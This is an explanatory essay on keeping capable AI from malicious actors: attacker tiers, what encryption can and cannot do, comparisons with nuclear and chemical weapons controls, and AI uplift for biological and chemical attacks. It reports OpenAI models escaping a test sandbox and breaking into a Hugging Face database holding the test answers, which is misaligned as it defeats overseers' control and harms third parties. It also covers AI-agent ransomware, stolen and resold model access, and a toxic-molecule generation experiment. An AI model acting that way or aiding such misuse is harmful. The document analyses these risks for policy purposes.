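# Keeping powerful AI out of malicious hands: the weapons comparison, access control and cryptographic safeguards

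## What is to be protected, from whom, and what encryption can do

General-purpose AI systems are programs that learn patterns from very large amounts of data and then handle many kinds of work. They write software, summarise research, answer expert questions in biology and chemistry and, when linked to other tools, carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. People who want to do harm can use the same abilities. Some people therefore compare the most capable systems with nuclear or chemical weapons, and argue that their use should run only through secured, authenticated and encrypted channels. The argument has four premises:

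1. Powerful AI can give a small group the means of mass harm.
2. Some groups would use it for that.
3. Developers and governments can restrict who has access to it.
4. Cryptography can enforce the restriction.

One can accept any of these claims and still doubt the next. The first is about uplift, meaning how much more likely or more able a person is to complete a harmful task with AI than with the other tools available. Relevant evidence includes laboratory trials with novices, records of AI-assisted break-ins, and the history of how states and sects acquired their weapons. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review with more than 100 contributing experts, reports that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. That is weaker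 than finding that the models would help, and the review leaves open how far the difficulty of getting materials still holds novices back.

The second premise concerns motive. Crime reports show that criminals will use AI against strangers at scale. *JadePuffer returns with ransomware built to target AI models and infrastructure* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes an extortion operation that an AI agent carried out from the first break-in to the destruction of databases. *AI-powered campaign steals 50k secrets from 400 orgs* (Cimpanu, 2026) reports a campaign that took more than 50,000 passwords, tokens and keys from over 400 organisations. But extortionists need victims who can pay, so extortion is a poor guide to how many people want mass death.

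*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) gives rough ratings of how ready the technology behind the third premise is. It rates controlled access for a limited set of users as high, the protection of weights as medium, and models that run only on particular hardware as low, which on its scale means that there is no working prototype. The fourth premise depends on whether the mathematics holds and on who has the keys. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026), which relays a Financial Times story of December 2026, US officials revealed that OpenAI and Anthropic had both built software able to break certain encryption standards. The fourth premise depends even more on what one expects encryption to do.

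### Three routes to a capability

A model consists mainly of its weights, which are numbers set during training that determine how it responds. Running the trained model, called inference, means using the weights to calculate an answer from the user's words. Answering a query costs far less than training the model. RAND (2024), a US research organisation, cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, against an estimated running cost of less than half a cent per thousand tokens (words or pieces of words). Someone with a copy of the weights needs only computing power and the architecture, the model's structural plan, which the weights themselves may reveal. They can then run the model without restrictions or monitoring.

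Developers differ in how much of a model they release. With a closed model, the weights stay with the developer or its chosen hosts, and customers use the model over a network, through an app or an interface for their own programs. Some developers also let customers train a closed model further without receiving its weights. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for anyone to download, run and alter, sometimes with the training data and code.

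A malicious actor is a person, group or state that intends to use AI to do serious harm. Such an actor can get an AI capability by using a service, stealing or copying the model behind it, or downloading a published model.

Using the service requires only an account, which can be someone else's. In the summer of 2026 the security firm Symantec ran a decoy that posed as an unprotected AI server. Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026) reports that an attacker's program sent the decoy its complete working instructions for planning and carrying out break-ins, which were meant for a live model. The decoy logged more than 127,000 outside requests, many of them attempts with stolen keys. Attackers who use other people's access leave the owner with the bill, stay anonymous and avoid bans on their own accounts. LB.ua's *FT* (2026),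 a Ukrainian summary of Financial Times reporting, says that Google's threat researchers found underground sellers offering access to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI at up to 97% off. Some sellers promise a free replacement if the developer blocks the account.

Stealing the weights is much harder. RAND lists 38 kinds of attack that could contribute to a theft, from stolen passwords to bribery and armed break-in. As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft. RAND had already counted at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. Both can be true because a model can leak through someone who had permission to hold it.

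An actor can also copy a model's abilities without access to its weights through distillation, which means training a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher". Some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models this way with as few as 1,000 examples. Ordinary customers receive the teacher's answers, so securing the weights does not prevent distillation.

People can download an open-weight model legally and without an account. They can strip its safeguards more easily than a closed model's and use it without anyone monitoring them, and the developer cannot recall it. Bengio and colleagues put the best open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones on prominent tests. If that still holds, securing a closed model delays the spread of its abilities by months. RAND points out that once a developer has published a model, securing particular copies of it no longer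 has any value.

### From lone amateurs to states

RAND sorts attackers by the people, time and money behind a single operation. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, reproduce the scale, which has five ranks:

| Rank | People and time | Budget, up to | Who operates at this rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One person with some professional skill, several days | $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
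| 2 | One broadly capable person, several weeks | $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| 3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months | $1 million | Criminal syndicates, well-resourced terrorist groups, industrial spies; also insiders |
| 4 | One hundred specialists, a year | $10 million | Leading state-sponsored groups and many foreign intelligence agencies |
| 5 | One thousand specialists ahead of the public state of the art, years | $1 billion | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states |

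RAND matches each rank with a security level, SL1 to SL5, that a developer would need to withstand attackers of that rank. Insiders fit the scale awkwardly because a disgruntled researcher has little money but already works inside the building. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues keep insiders at rank 3 because a robust defence against them costs about as much as one against a syndicate.

The scale measures the capacity to break in, not the wish or the ability to cause a catastrophe. A lone amateur is unlikely to steal terabytes of weights from a guarded data centre, but can open an account or download a published model in an afternoon. A leading intelligence agency can get a model in any of these three ways, but may need it less, because it already employs the experts an amateur would want the AI to replace. Weight security therefore matters least against the actors AI could help most, at least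 until a more capable group steals the weights and passes them on. AI may also move attackers up the scale. The researchers who studied the program in Symantec's decoy thought that it lowered the skill needed for a broad campaign, so one person with a capable model may come to operate above rank 1.

### Harm that nobody ordered

Every rank in the table assumes a human with a goal, but in July 2026 OpenAI disclosed a break-in that no person had ordered. According to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*, models without their usual guardrails escaped from OpenAI's isolated environment during a test of hacking ability that the company had ordered. They broke into a database at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI tools and content, including the answers to the test. The public had no access to these models, so stricter identity checks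 on customers and better encryption of their connections would not have prevented the break-in.

Barnett and colleagues list misuse and loss of control as separate risks, and Bengio and colleagues separate malicious use from malfunctions. The two risks differ in who set the harmful goal, regardless of who carried it out. In the JadePuffer extortion, an AI agent performed the attack, but a person had set out to extort, so it counts as misuse. Some defences help against both risks. Tight control over where model weights can be sent, for example, would hinder both a thief and a model that tried to copy itself to an outside server. However, the argument from malicious actors covers only misuse, and a perfect solution to misuse would still leave the risk of loss of control.

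### Keys and signatures

Encryption turns a readable message into ciphertext, which looks like noise to anyone without the right key. In symmetric encryption, the same key encrypts and decrypts the message. The sender uses the key *k* to turn the message *m* into ciphertext *c* = E(*k*, *m*), and the recipient recovers *m* = D(*k*, *c*). The method E is public, and only *k* has to be kept secret. With a 256-bit key, the common standard AES has 2^256 possible keys, far too many to try in turn. Symmetric encryption is fast enough for a file of many terabytes, but both parties must first find a way to share *k*.

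Public-key encryption avoids that difficulty. Each party generates a public key to share freely and a private key to keep secret. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the private key can decrypt it. The method is slow, so programs usually encrypt the data with a fresh symmetric key and then encrypt that short key with the recipient's public key. Criminals use the same design. The Hacker News' *New ENCFORGE Ransomware Targets AI Model Files in Langflow RCE Attack* (2026) describes extortion software that encrypts model weights with AES and then encrypts the AES key with the attacker's public key, locking the owner out of the model.

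A key pair can also be used to create a digital signature. The holder of the private key computes a short tag from a message, and anyone with the public key can check that this private key made the tag and that nobody has altered the message since. The check doesn't show whether the right person held the private key, and the 50,000 stolen secrets in Cimpanu's report suggest that the wrong person might often hold it.

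Security engineers also distinguish between data in transit, at rest and in use. Encryption can protect data in transit between machines and data at rest on a disk. Data in use is harder to protect, because an ordinary program has to decrypt data before it can calculate with it. Confidential computing is one attempt to protect data in use, by running the program in a hardware-protected area that the machine's owner and operator cannot read. There are also mathematical methods for calculating directly on encrypted data, but they are much slower.

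### One prompt, there and back

Suppose someone types a question to a closed model on a laptop.

1. On the laptop the prompt is plain text. The user can read it, and so can any spyware on the machine.
2. The laptop and the provider's server agree on a symmetric key. In the usual method the laptop picks a secret number *a* and sends g^*a*, calculated in a number system where undoing the step is impractical; the server picks *b* and sends g^*b*. Each side can now compute g^*ab* and derive the key from it, while an eavesdropper who saw both messages cannot feasibly do so. The server also signs the exchange, and shows a certificate in which a trusted authority vouches that the signing key belongs to that web address. The prompt has not yet left the laptop.
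3. On the wireless network and the cables beyond it, the prompt is ciphertext. An observer learns which service the user contacted, when, and roughly how much data passed.
4. At the provider's front server the encrypted connection ends, and the server decrypts the prompt. The provider can read it here. So can its classifier, a program that flags or blocks prompts and answers that look harmful.
5. The prompt goes on, perhaps encrypted again for the trip inside the data centre, to a machine that holds the weights. There it sits readable in memory during inference, and so do the weights, unless special hardware shields them from whoever controls the machine.
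6. The answer is readable at the provider, where a classifier may check it too, then ciphertext on the network and plain text again on the laptop. If the provider keeps a log, it will normally encrypt the disk, but it has the key and can read the log whenever it chooses.

The padlock in the browser's address bar shows that data is encrypted during the third step and the corresponding part of the return trip. When an open-weight model runs on the user's own laptop, only the first step remains, and there is no provider to read anything.

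### Four meanings of "encrypted channel"

A demand that powerful AI should run only through a "secure, encrypted channel" may have any of four aims. One is to hide prompts from outsiders. Encryption in transit does this well, for honest and malicious users alike. Another is to prove who the user is. A password or digital signature shows that the user knows or holds a secret, but the provider must link that secret to a person in some other way, such as by checking an identity document.

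Protecting the weights from theft requires encryption at rest and strict limits on which people and machines may decrypt them, since the weights must be readable somewhere to be used. The remaining aim is to prove which software is running. To do this, a chip issues an attestation, a signed statement about the hardware and the program on it, and the other party checks the signature before sending a prompt or releasing a key.

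A system can achieve one of these aims without achieving the others. For example, a model server that encrypts every connection but requires no password lets malicious users in and keeps their prompts private along with everyone else's.

A system that achieves all four still does not check what the user intends. A chemist who plans to poison people may have a genuine passport and a paid account in her own name. Her connection is private and her identity is verified. The weights stay in the data centre, and the chip correctly attests that the approved software is running. All these safeguards work, but she still gets her answer unless someone or something judges her purpose or her request. The provider can ask about her purpose before granting access, an arrangement known as trusted access, but she may lie. It can also have a classifier or a human reviewer read her prompts, but only if they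 are readable at the fourth step. A channel that hid prompts from the provider as well as from outsiders would prevent this review.

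## The comparison with nuclear and chemical weapons

The weapons comparison rests on two claims. The first is that a few people with a capable model could kill on the scale of a nuclear or chemical attack. The second is that governments could keep AI from almost everyone who might want to use it as a weapon, as they have done with nuclear and chemical weapons. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes both claims. It argues that comparing AI with electricity or the printing press understates the danger, and that a better comparison is nuclear, chemical and biological technology, which is dual-use (it has both civilian and military uses). Only experiments can settle how much AI adds to a killer's abilities. Decades of experience with treaties, suppliers and locks can help in judging the claim about control.

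### Scarce material, and a treaty built on it

A nuclear bomb needs fissile material, either plutonium or uranium with a high share of the isotope uranium-235. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% of that isotope, most power reactors use fuel with 3 to 5%, and bomb-makers usually want around 90%. Enriching uranium that far takes halls of centrifuges, while producing plutonium takes a reactor and a chemical plant to separate it from the spent fuel. A group that understands the physics may still have no bomb, because it cannot make the material and nobody will sell it any.

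Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) keep track of this material. Each state declares what it holds and where. The inspectors weigh and sample the material, put seals and cameras on the stores, and compare their results with the state's records to see if any is missing. The agency's benchmark for concern is 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 8 kilograms of plutonium. A state can pass every check at its declared sites while doing secret weapons work elsewhere, as Iraq did before the 1991 Gulf War. The agency has since gained wider rights to search for hidden sites. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), South Africa's dismantling of its own nuclear programme also helped the IAEA work out what it takes to confirm that a country has no undeclared facilities.

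The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, allows the five states that had tested a bomb before 1967 to keep their weapons. In return, they promise not to pass them on and to negotiate in good faith about disarmament. The other members give up nuclear weapons and accept inspections in exchange for access to civilian nuclear technology. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. Nine states have nuclear weapons today, and no terrorist group has ever set off a nuclear explosion.

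That bargain took more than twenty years to reach. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled all dangerous nuclear activity. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to cement American dominance. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reports Boudreaux and colleagues' view that the NPT became possible only once each superpower was vulnerable to the other and both gained from keeping the number of nuclear states small. Boudreaux and colleagues expect no comparable agreement on AI until the major powers agree on what stability would mean.

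Exporters add their own controls, which come closest of all the nuclear controls to addressing what a buyer intends. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, made up of exporting states, coordinates rules on what its members may sell. An exporter may also ask for an end-user certificate, in which the buyer states who will use the goods and for what. American law goes further for civil nuclear cooperation. New Paradigms Forum's *A New Approach to Civil Nuclear Cooperation Policy* explains that a partner country must commit to peaceful use and IAEA safeguards, and may not enrich, reprocess or pass on American-supplied material without consent. New Paradigms Forum's *Chinese Technology Transfer Challenges to U.S. Export Control Policy* adds that American officials promote agreed procedures for verifying end users.

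### A lock inside the weapon

Scarcity does nothing to stop someone who already has a finished bomb, so American engineers developed the permissive action link (PAL), a coded lock in the weapon. Without the right code, the circuits that prepare the weapon for arming stay off. Bellovin (2004), in *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography*, calls it a "cryptographic combination lock" meant to stop enemy countries, terrorists, rogue or pressured American troops, and America's own allies. The allies were the original reason, since the United States kept nuclear weapons on their soil. A post on a cryptography mailing list, *When your security is too secure*, adds the fear that Warsaw Pact forces would overrun a base before anyone could use or remove its weapons.

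An American government paper on the website The President and the Bomb describes the early locks as electromechanical switches that took a single four-digit code and supplemented administrative controls. Four digits allow only 10,000 combinations, so such a lock also depends on guards and on the mechanism being hard to reach. Later weapons could have devices that detect tampering and disable critical parts. One designer, whom Bellovin quotes, thought that bypassing a permissive action link (PAL) should be about as hard as removing a patient's tonsils from the wrong end. Deployment was slow, and in 1981, almost twenty years after PALs were invented, just over half of American nuclear weapons still had only mechanical locks.

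A PAL stops people without the code from using the weapon, but it doesn't determine whether those with the code should use it. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) points out that PALs constrain an individual who wants to launch, while the military as a whole remains free to do so. Like an encrypted channel, a PAL only keeps outsiders out, so someone else has to judge the authorised user.

### Chemical weapons and the ban on purposes

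Scarcity offers less protection against chemical weapons, because many of the ingredients and much of the equipment used to make them also have ordinary industrial uses. The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), in force since 1997, therefore relies more on declarations and inspections. Its members may not develop, produce, stockpile, transfer or use chemical weapons, and must destroy any they have. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) describes how the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) verifies the destruction and how the treaty also encourages peaceful chemistry in industry, farming and research.

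Inspectors monitor chemicals on three lists, called schedules. Schedule 1 contains chemicals with almost no civilian use, such as sarin. A member state may hold at most one tonne of these in total, for purposes such as medicine, research and protection. Schedule 2 contains dangerous chemicals with limited commercial uses. Schedule 3 contains chemicals that industry makes in bulk, such as phosgene, which was used as a poison gas in the First World War and is also a raw material for plastics. Companies that handle listed chemicals above set amounts report to their government, which reports to the OPCW, and inspectors visit some of the plants.

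The lists guide inspectors but do not limit the ban. Under the treaty's general purpose criterion, any toxic chemical or precursor counts as a weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose and held in types and quantities that fit that purpose. Chlorine, for example, is on no schedule and a waterworks may buy it by the tonne, but an air force that drops it on a town has used a chemical weapon. The criterion also covers poisons not yet invented. Because inspectors cannot see a purpose, the clause on types and quantities matters a great deal. It gives them grounds to question a small workshop that holds enough of a precursor for a large factory.

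*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) recommends the chemical weapons regime as a model for AI, because it works even where harmful use is hard to tell from legitimate use and production is easy to hide. This overstates the regime's success with concealed weapons. It has worked well for declared weapons, and the United States destroyed the last declared stockpile in 2023. But although any member can demand a short-notice "challenge inspection" of another, none did in the treaty's first 25 years. Syria joined in 2013, but the treaty did not prevent later sarin and chlorine attacks that OPCW investigators attributed to the Syrian air force.

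### What Aum Shinrikyo managed

Treaties bind states, but the access argument is mostly about smaller groups. The best-known is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese sect that set out to make weapons of mass destruction. In June 1994 its members released sarin in the city of Matsumoto and killed eight people. On 20 March 1995 they released it on five Tokyo subway trains during the morning rush. That attack killed thirteen people, and a fourteenth died of her injuries in 2020. Thousands sought treatment.

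Few terrorist groups have had as many resources. The sect had thousands of followers, a great deal of money, university-trained scientists, front companies that bought chemicals, and a plant meant to produce sarin by the tonne. The plant never worked properly. For the Tokyo attack, members who feared a police raid hurriedly made a small, impure batch and released it by a crude method. The sect also spent years on biological weapons, but its attempts to spread anthrax and botulinum toxin killed nobody.

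Aum Shinrikyo is firmer evidence of motive than ransomware gangs are, because it wanted mass death and spent years pursuing it. It is only one case, though, and what it shows about uplift is less clear. The sect had enough money, ingredients and textbook chemistry, but it failed at large-scale production, purity and delivery. If a model can guide people through that practical work, AI removes the obstacle that mattered in Tokyo. If it mainly supplies what a trained chemist already knows, Aum would have gained little, although a group without a chemist might gain more.

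Making sarin left residues in the soil near the sect's compound. Police found them before the Tokyo attack, and a newspaper reported the finding on 1 January 1995, but the authorities acted too late. A person who runs a downloaded model at home leaves no such residue.

### Chips in place of uranium

Hendrycks and his co-authors want superpowers to deter one another and to cooperate to keep dangerous AI from "rogue actors", by which they mean terrorist groups and small pariah states. Their non-proliferation plan covers chips, model weights, and the use of finished models.

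They propose treating advanced AI chips the way states treat enriched uranium. Both are difficult to make, and their production is concentrated. They also argue that the amount of computing power largely determines what a model can do, much as the amount of fissile material influences a bomb's yield, and they cite a correlation of over 95% between computing power and scores on standard tests. A seller would apply for a licence that names the chips, the recipient and any planned transfer. Firms with a good record could skip the licence if they reported every resale or move. Officers would check the chips on site against the inventory, tamper-evident cameras would monitor them between inspections, and obsolete chips would be disposed of under supervision. The chips might also be designed to stop working unless their authorisation is regularly renewed.

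The comparison with nuclear weapons is inexact. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) observes that a chip is more like a centrifuge than uranium, because it is where the process happens. Chips are also not radioactive, which makes them harder to detect at a border. Inspectors would also lack their best tool, physical sampling. A uranium sample shows whether a plant is making reactor fuel or weapons material, but *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) notes that an inspector in a data centre would find no physical trace that distinguishes a permitted computation from a forbidden one.

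*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* takes a more optimistic view, arguing that, with enough preparation, chip-based checks would mostly face problems that arms control has already solved, such as secrecy, cost and legal obstacles. The claim applies to treaties on very large training runs, and the paper accepts that these checks cannot address every important risk. Within those limits the claim is plausible, because training the largest models takes buildings full of chips.

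However, misusing a model requires only a copy of it. Each nuclear bomb needs its own fissile material, whereas copying a model costs almost nothing and running the copy takes far less hardware than training did. According to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, nuclear proliferation offers no obvious parallel to the release of weights. Chip controls are much better at limiting who can make a frontier model than at limiting who can use one.

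Hendrycks and colleagues say that weights which could help build weapons of mass destruction would be "irreversibly proliferated" once published, and they want an international ban on publishing models as capable as expert virologists. They also want weights secured against theft by well-resourced terrorists and ideologically motivated insiders. They consider protection against the strongest states implausible, partly because US companies would have to drive out many of their foreign researchers. Toby Ord, whose work Hatz summarises, documents how Soviet spies got through the security of the Manhattan Project, which gives some support to that pessimism. The plan therefore depends on any state that steals a model keeping it from terrorists.

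### Customer checks and coded unlocking

Hendrycks and his co-authors would have companies verify customers before lifting restrictions. A virologist who studies pathogens could get access, while a new anonymous account would remain under the standard safeguards. This corresponds to the end-user certificate but improves on it in one way, because a company that runs a closed model can read each request and cut off a customer mid-conversation. An exporter whose goods have left port depends on the buyer's word and perhaps a later visit.

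However, the AI company has far more customers to check. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within months, whereas a seller of reactor parts deals with a few buyers who have physical premises and government backing. The AI company's product is also text, which inspectors can't weigh later to see if any is missing, as they can with nuclear material. And because accounts are stolen and resold, the person using one may not be the person the company checked.

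The general purpose criterion also has a counterpart in terms of use that forbid harmful purposes instead of whole subjects. These terms are harder to enforce because AI use involves no quantities of material that could help show a user's purpose. An emergency doctor, a novelist and a poisoner could all ask how nerve agents act on the body in exactly the same words. A company can look at the rest of the conversation and at the customer's profession, but that is weaker evidence than a tonne of precursor stored where it has no legitimate use.

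In *AI and the A-bomb*, an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Klyman and Piliero (2024) quote Jason Matheny, a former US deputy national security adviser, who wanted to find "the permissive action link for AI", a safety technology that each side would want its competitors to use. Permissive action links are locks that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. Closed models are already controlled more strictly than this, because customers never hold the model itself.

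A coded lock would matter more for weights that have left the developer's premises, but encryption protects those only until someone decrypts them to run the model. The coded lock on a nuclear weapon, called a permissive action link (PAL), is built in so that cutting it out breaks the weapon. Anyone who copies decrypted weights, however, has a working model with no lock. A president may serve a whole term without authorizing the use of a nuclear weapon, but a commercial model has to be unlocked for every customer all day, nearly always for harmless work, so a code alone does little to keep out malicious use.

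Klyman and Piliero describe American sharing of permissive action link (PAL) technology with the Soviet Union as a precedent for cooperation with China. Jeffrey Ding's 2024 study suggests that such sharing depends heavily on the technology involved. Ding examined American attempts, some of them failures, to cooperate on nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union and later Russia, and with China. As Hatz summarises the study, more complex technologies require close technical cooperation and a high degree of trust, because each side risks exposing sensitive information. Ding applies this to proposals for PALs for AI. A government can describe the idea of a coded switch to a rival without revealing much, but explaining a lock that is built into the design of a chip or model could require explaining that design too.

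RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) draws a similar warning from the PAL case, that help with safety may also advance a rival's capabilities. It suggests that risk management protocols and incident reporting may be safer subjects than technology. It also stresses early contact between experts, which is difficult now even in the nuclear field. China and the United States jointly opened a nuclear security centre outside Beijing ten years ago, but NTI (2026), a nuclear security non-profit, says that strategic competition has since derailed official engagement. In July 2026 NTI helped to host unofficial talks at the same centre. Sharing locks with a rival state would help keep AI from terrorists only indirectly, by making that state less likely to lose control of its models.

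### Does a poor fit matter?

Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear record. They cover the early history of a new technology, international security, institutions and treaties, and domestic safety rules. They usually justify the comparison by the scale of possible harm, dual use and strategic importance. They also concede large differences: software is intangible and hard to monitor, AI advances faster, private firms lead its development, and no event like Hiroshima has produced agreement about the danger.

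Hatz's main finding is that much of the work drawing on nuclear history does not depend on AI closely resembling nuclear weapons. Nuclear history supplies concepts, such as deterrence, that stay useful when conditions differ. It also offers warnings, and readers can learn even from a nuclear policy that would fail for AI. The grand schemes of the 1940s also make ambitious proposals easier to discuss. These points seem right, but the sample favors writers who found the comparison useful. Hatz included only works that set out to draw insights from the nuclear domain and made recommendations, which would have excluded most writers who had found nothing to learn there.

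The access argument uses the analogy to justify transferring actual controls from weapons to AI, the one use that Hatz's defence does not cover. Hatz acknowledges that such a transfer requires the two domains to be alike in the relevant respects.

Kahn and Horowitz reject the nuclear comparison in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025). They argue that AI is useful almost everywhere, while nuclear power provides less than a tenth of the world's energy and the most important geopolitical use of nuclear technology is the bomb. The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) partly answers this argument, because chemistry is also useful almost everywhere and states still banned its use for killing. But that ban depends on plants and quantities that inspectors can measure.

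Kahn and Horowitz also say that AI has no input like plutonium that a cartel could withhold. Chip production is concentrated today, but they point to large-scale smuggling and expect Chinese firms to catch up, so export controls can only delay access to chips. *Superintelligence Strategy* also expects only partial success from its chip locks, which should reduce the number of smuggled chips that work. The two sides are close on this point but differ over how much the delay is worth. It is worth little unless governments also restrict the publication of open-weight models, because these follow closed models so closely.

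Their third objection is that nuclear weapons have binary value, since even one crude bomb transforms a state's position, whereas AI's value rises gradually. That difference matters for rivalry between states, but for a malicious individual there may still be a threshold at which a model can guide an untrained person through a task that used to need an expert. The proposed red line at expert virologists is based on the assumption that such a threshold exists. Gradual progress makes the line hard to place, and each year cheaper models will get closer to it.

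Kahn and Horowitz add that having more physics PhDs makes it easier for a country to acquire such weapons, and that nobody regulates degrees like weapons. The second claim isn't quite true, because Britain requires many foreign postgraduates in sensitive subjects to get security clearance before they enrol. A PhD also takes years and produces only one physicist, who can't be copied as an AI model can.

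Klyman and Piliero object that nuclear technology has a clear line between peaceful and military use, while AI has none. They draw the nuclear line too sharply. They say that reprocessing spent fuel to extract plutonium has no peaceful purpose, but France does it on an industrial scale to make reactor fuel, and the same type of centrifuge can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb. Still, inspectors can measure how enriched the uranium is, and they have no comparable way to examine a model that helps design medicines and tell whether it is also helping someone make poison.

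Both pairs of critics would rather govern conduct. Kahn and Horowitz favour standards bodies like those for aviation and telecommunications. Klyman and Piliero want risk assessments by companies and pledges between states, such as the 2015 promise by Barack Obama and Xi Jinping not to steal intellectual property by hacking. These are reasonable ways to deal with governments and firms, but not with a group like Aum Shinrikyo, which would not have agreed to such a pledge.

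### Before and after the weights are copied

The comparison looks different depending on who holds the weights.

| | Nuclear weapons | Chemical weapons | Closed model | Open-weight or leaked model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of another copy | Kilograms of new fissile material | New precursors and skilled production for each batch | Almost nothing for whoever has the weights; customers get only answers | Almost nothing |
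| Detectability | High: measurable material, radioactive traces of tests | Moderate: residues and unusual purchases, but small-scale work can hide | Large data centres are visible; the purpose of a computation is not | Very low on private machines |
| Civilian use | Power, medicine and research | Throughout industry | Throughout the economy | Throughout the economy |
| Number of holders | Nine states | A few states, and at least one sect | Tens of developers, plus their hosts | Anyone with a copy |
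| Can release be undone? | Partly: states can recover material and dismantle weapons | Partly: states can destroy stocks, but knowledge remains | Yes for access, no for answers already given | No |

The comparison is useful for closed models because a small number of companies control the supply. They can ask who their customers are, refuse them, keep records and withdraw access. Governments can find those companies and hold them responsible, as they do with exporters. The comparison is less useful for inspection. The Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, notes that the United States detected the first Soviet atomic test with paper filters on weather aircraft, but it expects no equivalent signal when a rival first deploys a superintelligent AI. Inspectors of closed models would need access to a company's records and staff, since they could learn little from the building alone.

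Once someone has copied a model's weights in usable form, the supplier can no longer deny that person access. Customer checks screen only people who still request access from the supplier. Codes protect only copies that still require them, and no agency can count the copies that don't. Chip controls may slow people who want to run the model on a large scale.

The existing controls on nuclear and chemical weapons would still apply, however. A person with a stolen model has no more uranium than before, and still has to buy chemicals and handle them without being poisoned or noticed. Copied weights therefore add least to the nuclear danger. They could add more to the chemical danger, because the materials are easier to get and a model might supply the skill that Aum lacked. An attack on computer networks requires no controlled materials, so no treaty would hinder someone who used the model for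 one.

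## AI help with biological and chemical weapons

Killing many people with a disease or a poison requires planning the attack, acquiring materials and equipment, making the agent, and releasing it where it will reach people. AI may help a great deal at one stage and hardly at all at another. Aum Shinrikyo was competent at planning and buying supplies but bad at producing and releasing its poisons.

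AI advice helps most directly with planning, which is mostly reading and choosing between options. A large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, can summarise research, explain unfamiliar terms and help a beginner rule out ideas that will not work. Search engines and textbooks already do part of this, which limits how much an LLM adds.

A model can help with the paperwork for acquiring materials. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a procurement manager in Moscow who used Claude to find intermediaries and write enquiries that hid the Russian buyers of goods with both military and civilian uses. That case did not involve biological weapons. Suppliers can also refuse a well-written enquiry, and many firms that make DNA to order screen what customers ask for.

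Making the agent depends on tacit knowledge, the skill that people pick up through practice and find hard to put into words. A model can suggest what went wrong from a photograph of a failed experiment, but the user still needs a working laboratory and has to do the work without getting ill. How much AI would help with release is harder to assess, because nobody can ethically run the experiment and there is therefore little public evidence.

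A chemical attack needs enough poison for everyone it is meant to harm, whereas a contagious disease spreads by itself. A small laboratory could therefore in principle do far more damage with a disease than with a chemical, and most studies of how much AI helps attackers focus on biology.

### Forty thousand molecules

The best-known chemical experiment, described in *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022), predates ChatGPT. Fabio Urbina and Sean Ekins, two of the paper's four authors, worked for a small American company whose software proposed new drugs and normally avoided toxic molecules. For a Swiss conference on the misuse of new technology, they made the software look for toxicity instead. In less than six hours, it listed about 40,000 molecules that it predicted would be highly toxic. Some were known nerve agents, and others were new.

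The researchers made none of the molecules. A prediction of toxicity is a statistical estimate and may be wrong. Even a correct prediction does not show whether anyone can make the molecule, whether it is stable enough to store, or how to spread it without killing the maker first. Attackers also already have known poisons to choose from. Aum Shinrikyo used one that chemists had known for decades. New molecules could help someone avoid the lists that inspectors use, but the treaty ban on chemical weapons would still apply.

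The experiment matters more for access control, because the company ran a small specialised program on its own computer, and identity checks on the customers of large chatbots would not have affected it. Such programs have since become more capable in biology. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used AI to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and that 16 of the designs worked in the laboratory. The viruses attack *E. coli*, not people, and it took skilled scientists to turn the designs into working viruses.

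### How small gains might multiply

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that an attack takes six independent steps, each with a 50% chance of success. The chance of completing all six is 0.5^6, or about 1.6%. If AI raises the chance at each step to 70%, the overall chance becomes 0.7^6, or about 11.8%. Making success at each step 1.4 times as likely makes overall success about 7.5 times as likely. More generally, multiplying the chance of success at each of *n* independent steps by *r* multiplies the overall chance by *r*^*n*. A model that seems only mildly useful for any single task could therefore make a large difference to the whole project.

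A single hard step can still keep the overall chance of success low. Suppose one of the six steps has a 5% chance of success and AI cannot improve it, perhaps because it depends on a supplier agreeing to sell. Raising the other five from 50% to 70% then increases the overall chance more than fivefold, but only from 0.16% to 0.84%.

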